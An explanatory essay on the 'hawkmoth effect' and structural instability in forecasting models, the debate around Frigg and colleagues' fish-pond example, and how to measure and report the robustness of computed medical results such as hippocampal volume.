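All the models may be slightly wrong. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that this is a worse problem than an imprecise starting value. They imagine a pond of rapidly breeding fish, where r is the density of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster believes that r changes each week according to the chaotic rule r → 4r(1 − r). The true rule is

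r → 0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³)

The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 in one step. To allow for uncertainty about the starting density, Frigg and colleagues ran both rules from the same 1,024 nearby starting values. The forecasts overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. By then, the forecaster gave a high probability to densities that did not occur and a very low probability to those that did.

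They repeated this for 2,048 sets of starting values. After eight weeks, the forecaster's probabilities were close to the correct ones in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half they were about as far off as in the first example.

Frigg and colleagues also imagined the forecaster opening a casino and setting the odds with his four-week forecasts, which look much better. The gamblers know nothing he doesn't and follow simple rules, such as always betting on outcomes he gives a probability between 1/16 and 1/8. In the first example, seven of the nine gamblers had at least ten times their original money after 2,500 rounds. In a larger test with 2,048 casinos, each starting with £1,000,000, most went bankrupt after a few rounds and none survived beyond the fortieth.

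This failure is severe, but ordinary chaos largely explains it. The forecaster's rule is the one that doubled errors in the earlier example, so an error of 0.005 in the first week grows to about 0.64 by the eighth. Running the model from many starting values didn't help because all the runs used the same wrong rule. If the forecaster knew his rule could be wrong by up to 0.005, he could add a random change of up to that size at every step. His model would then allow the true path and give a wider range of possible densities, though still not the correct odds for a casino.

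The "hawkmoth effect" is the way a tiny error in a model can ruin its forecasts. It is named by analogy with the butterfly effect, where the tiny error is in the starting state. Frigg and colleagues think the hawkmoth effect is probably widespread among nonlinear models, so they want anyone who predicts with such a model to argue that it is structurally stable. This roughly means that a small change to the model's equations changes its possible histories only slightly.

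Eric Winsberg, William Goodwin and others have disputed this argument in several papers. Winsberg and Goodwin's *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments* (2016) takes the argument's presumed targets to include some climate-modelling projects. *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2022) treats the argument as one by analogy and looks for differences between the fish pond and scientists' models.

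*An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2017) presents the mathematical objection. A model is structurally unstable if, however small we require changes to its equations to be, at least one still alters its behaviour in the relevant way. The other changes may all be harmless, and the one exception may cause only a small error. Chaos is a much stronger condition, because it requires almost every small change in the starting state to lead eventually to a quite different state. Nabergall and colleagues point out that the solar system is structurally unstable, yet astronomers predict its movements very well.

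Nabergall and colleagues accept that small differences between models sometimes matter a great deal. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached New York, one leading weather model predicted its landfall accurately while another predicted that it would stay out at sea. But climate scientists find that most small changes, such as adjusting a parameter, do not have large effects. Nabergall and colleagues conclude that we have to examine the evidence separately for each model and each use.

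In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) reject these criticisms and maintain that model error limits probability forecasts in principle when a model is structurally unstable. In *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos*, Dethier (2021) considers chaos the wrong test because it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a serious error. The right test is whether the evidence for a hypothesis survives when we replace the model's assumptions with similar ones.

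Dethier's test seems the most useful. The fish pond shows that a model can be very close to the truth and still give terrible forecasts, but requiring a proof of structural stability would rule out models with excellent records. A weather forecaster can compare thousands of past forecasts with what happened. Someone predicting the climate of 2080 can't check that prediction this way, so she has more reason to vary the model's assumptions and see which conclusions remain.

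### Human experts vary too

A hospital should check how much its doctors' answers vary before rejecting a program for giving varying answers. For example, the four neuroradiologists who compared ordinary and accelerated brain scans showed low agreement in their ratings of image quality. Image quality leaves more room for personal taste than a diagnosis does, so this result doesn't measure how often radiologists disagree about disease.

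A hospital could measure that by giving a radiologist the same scans twice, some weeks apart and in a different order. If she changes her answer on a proportion d of them, and each reading has an independent probability q of a random slip, then

d = 2q(1 − q)

A radiologist who contradicts herself on 18 per cent of scans therefore has a slip rate of 10 per cent. If her sensitivity and specificity would otherwise be 95 per cent, her likelihood ratio falls from 19 to 6.1, as the program's did. A program with a flip rate of 5 per cent would be more reliable than she is if they were otherwise equally accurate.

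A program and a radiologist should be compared under the disturbances each will meet. A change of one brightness step per pixel may mislead the program but would be invisible to the radiologist, while fatigue at the end of a shift can affect only the radiologist. A second radiologist may notice different things and so can catch an error, but a second copy of the same program will usually repeat it. If a thousand hospitals use that program, they may all make the same mistake.

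### What to report with a computed result

A reader can judge a result much better if the report describes how it behaved under perturbation. Here is an invented example for a patient whose doctor wants to know whether the hippocampus is larger than 4 cubic centimetres:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Result | 4.2 cubic centimetres, with a standard deviation of 0.16 |
| Perturbations tried | 30 runs with random rounding and image noise as large as the variation between repeat scans |
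| Digits that survived | 1.4 |
| Runs that kept the conclusion | 27 of 30 were above 4 |
| Rule for abstaining | No verdict unless at least 95% of runs agree |
| Verdict | Undecided |

Calling a result "stable" means little without stating the kind and size of the perturbations. A diagnostic program can give the same answer under random rounding but a different one when the patient has a second scan. If attackers are a concern, random runs are not enough, and the report should give the result of a worst-case search or, preferably, a certified radius.

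The number of surviving digits measures something different from the share of runs that kept the conclusion. A volume with only 1.4 significant digits may be precise enough to show that the hippocampus is larger than 2 cubic centimetres, but even three digits may be too few if the volume is almost exactly at that threshold. For comparing groups of people, the Numerical-Population Variability Ratio is more useful than the number of significant digits in one person's measurement.

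The number of runs also matters. If all 30 runs agree, the true flip rate could still be almost 10 per cent, because at that rate 30 independent runs would all agree about 5 per cent of the time. Ruling out a flip rate above 1 per cent with the same confidence takes about 300 runs. This may be impractical for every patient, but a developer could do it once for a representative set of scans, including some close to the threshold.

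The laboratory should choose the rule for abstaining before it sees the results. Otherwise, it may be tempted to lower the required agreement from 95 to 90 per cent and call the patient's hippocampus normal. The right level of agreement depends on how serious a mistake would be and on what happens to undecided cases. If a second scan is cheap and a wrong diagnosis is dangerous, the laboratory should abstain often.

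None of these figures would reveal a program that adds 0.5 cubic centimetres to every volume. The report should also include a comparison of the method with measurements made by hand or from tissue, and a description of the kinds of patients compared.
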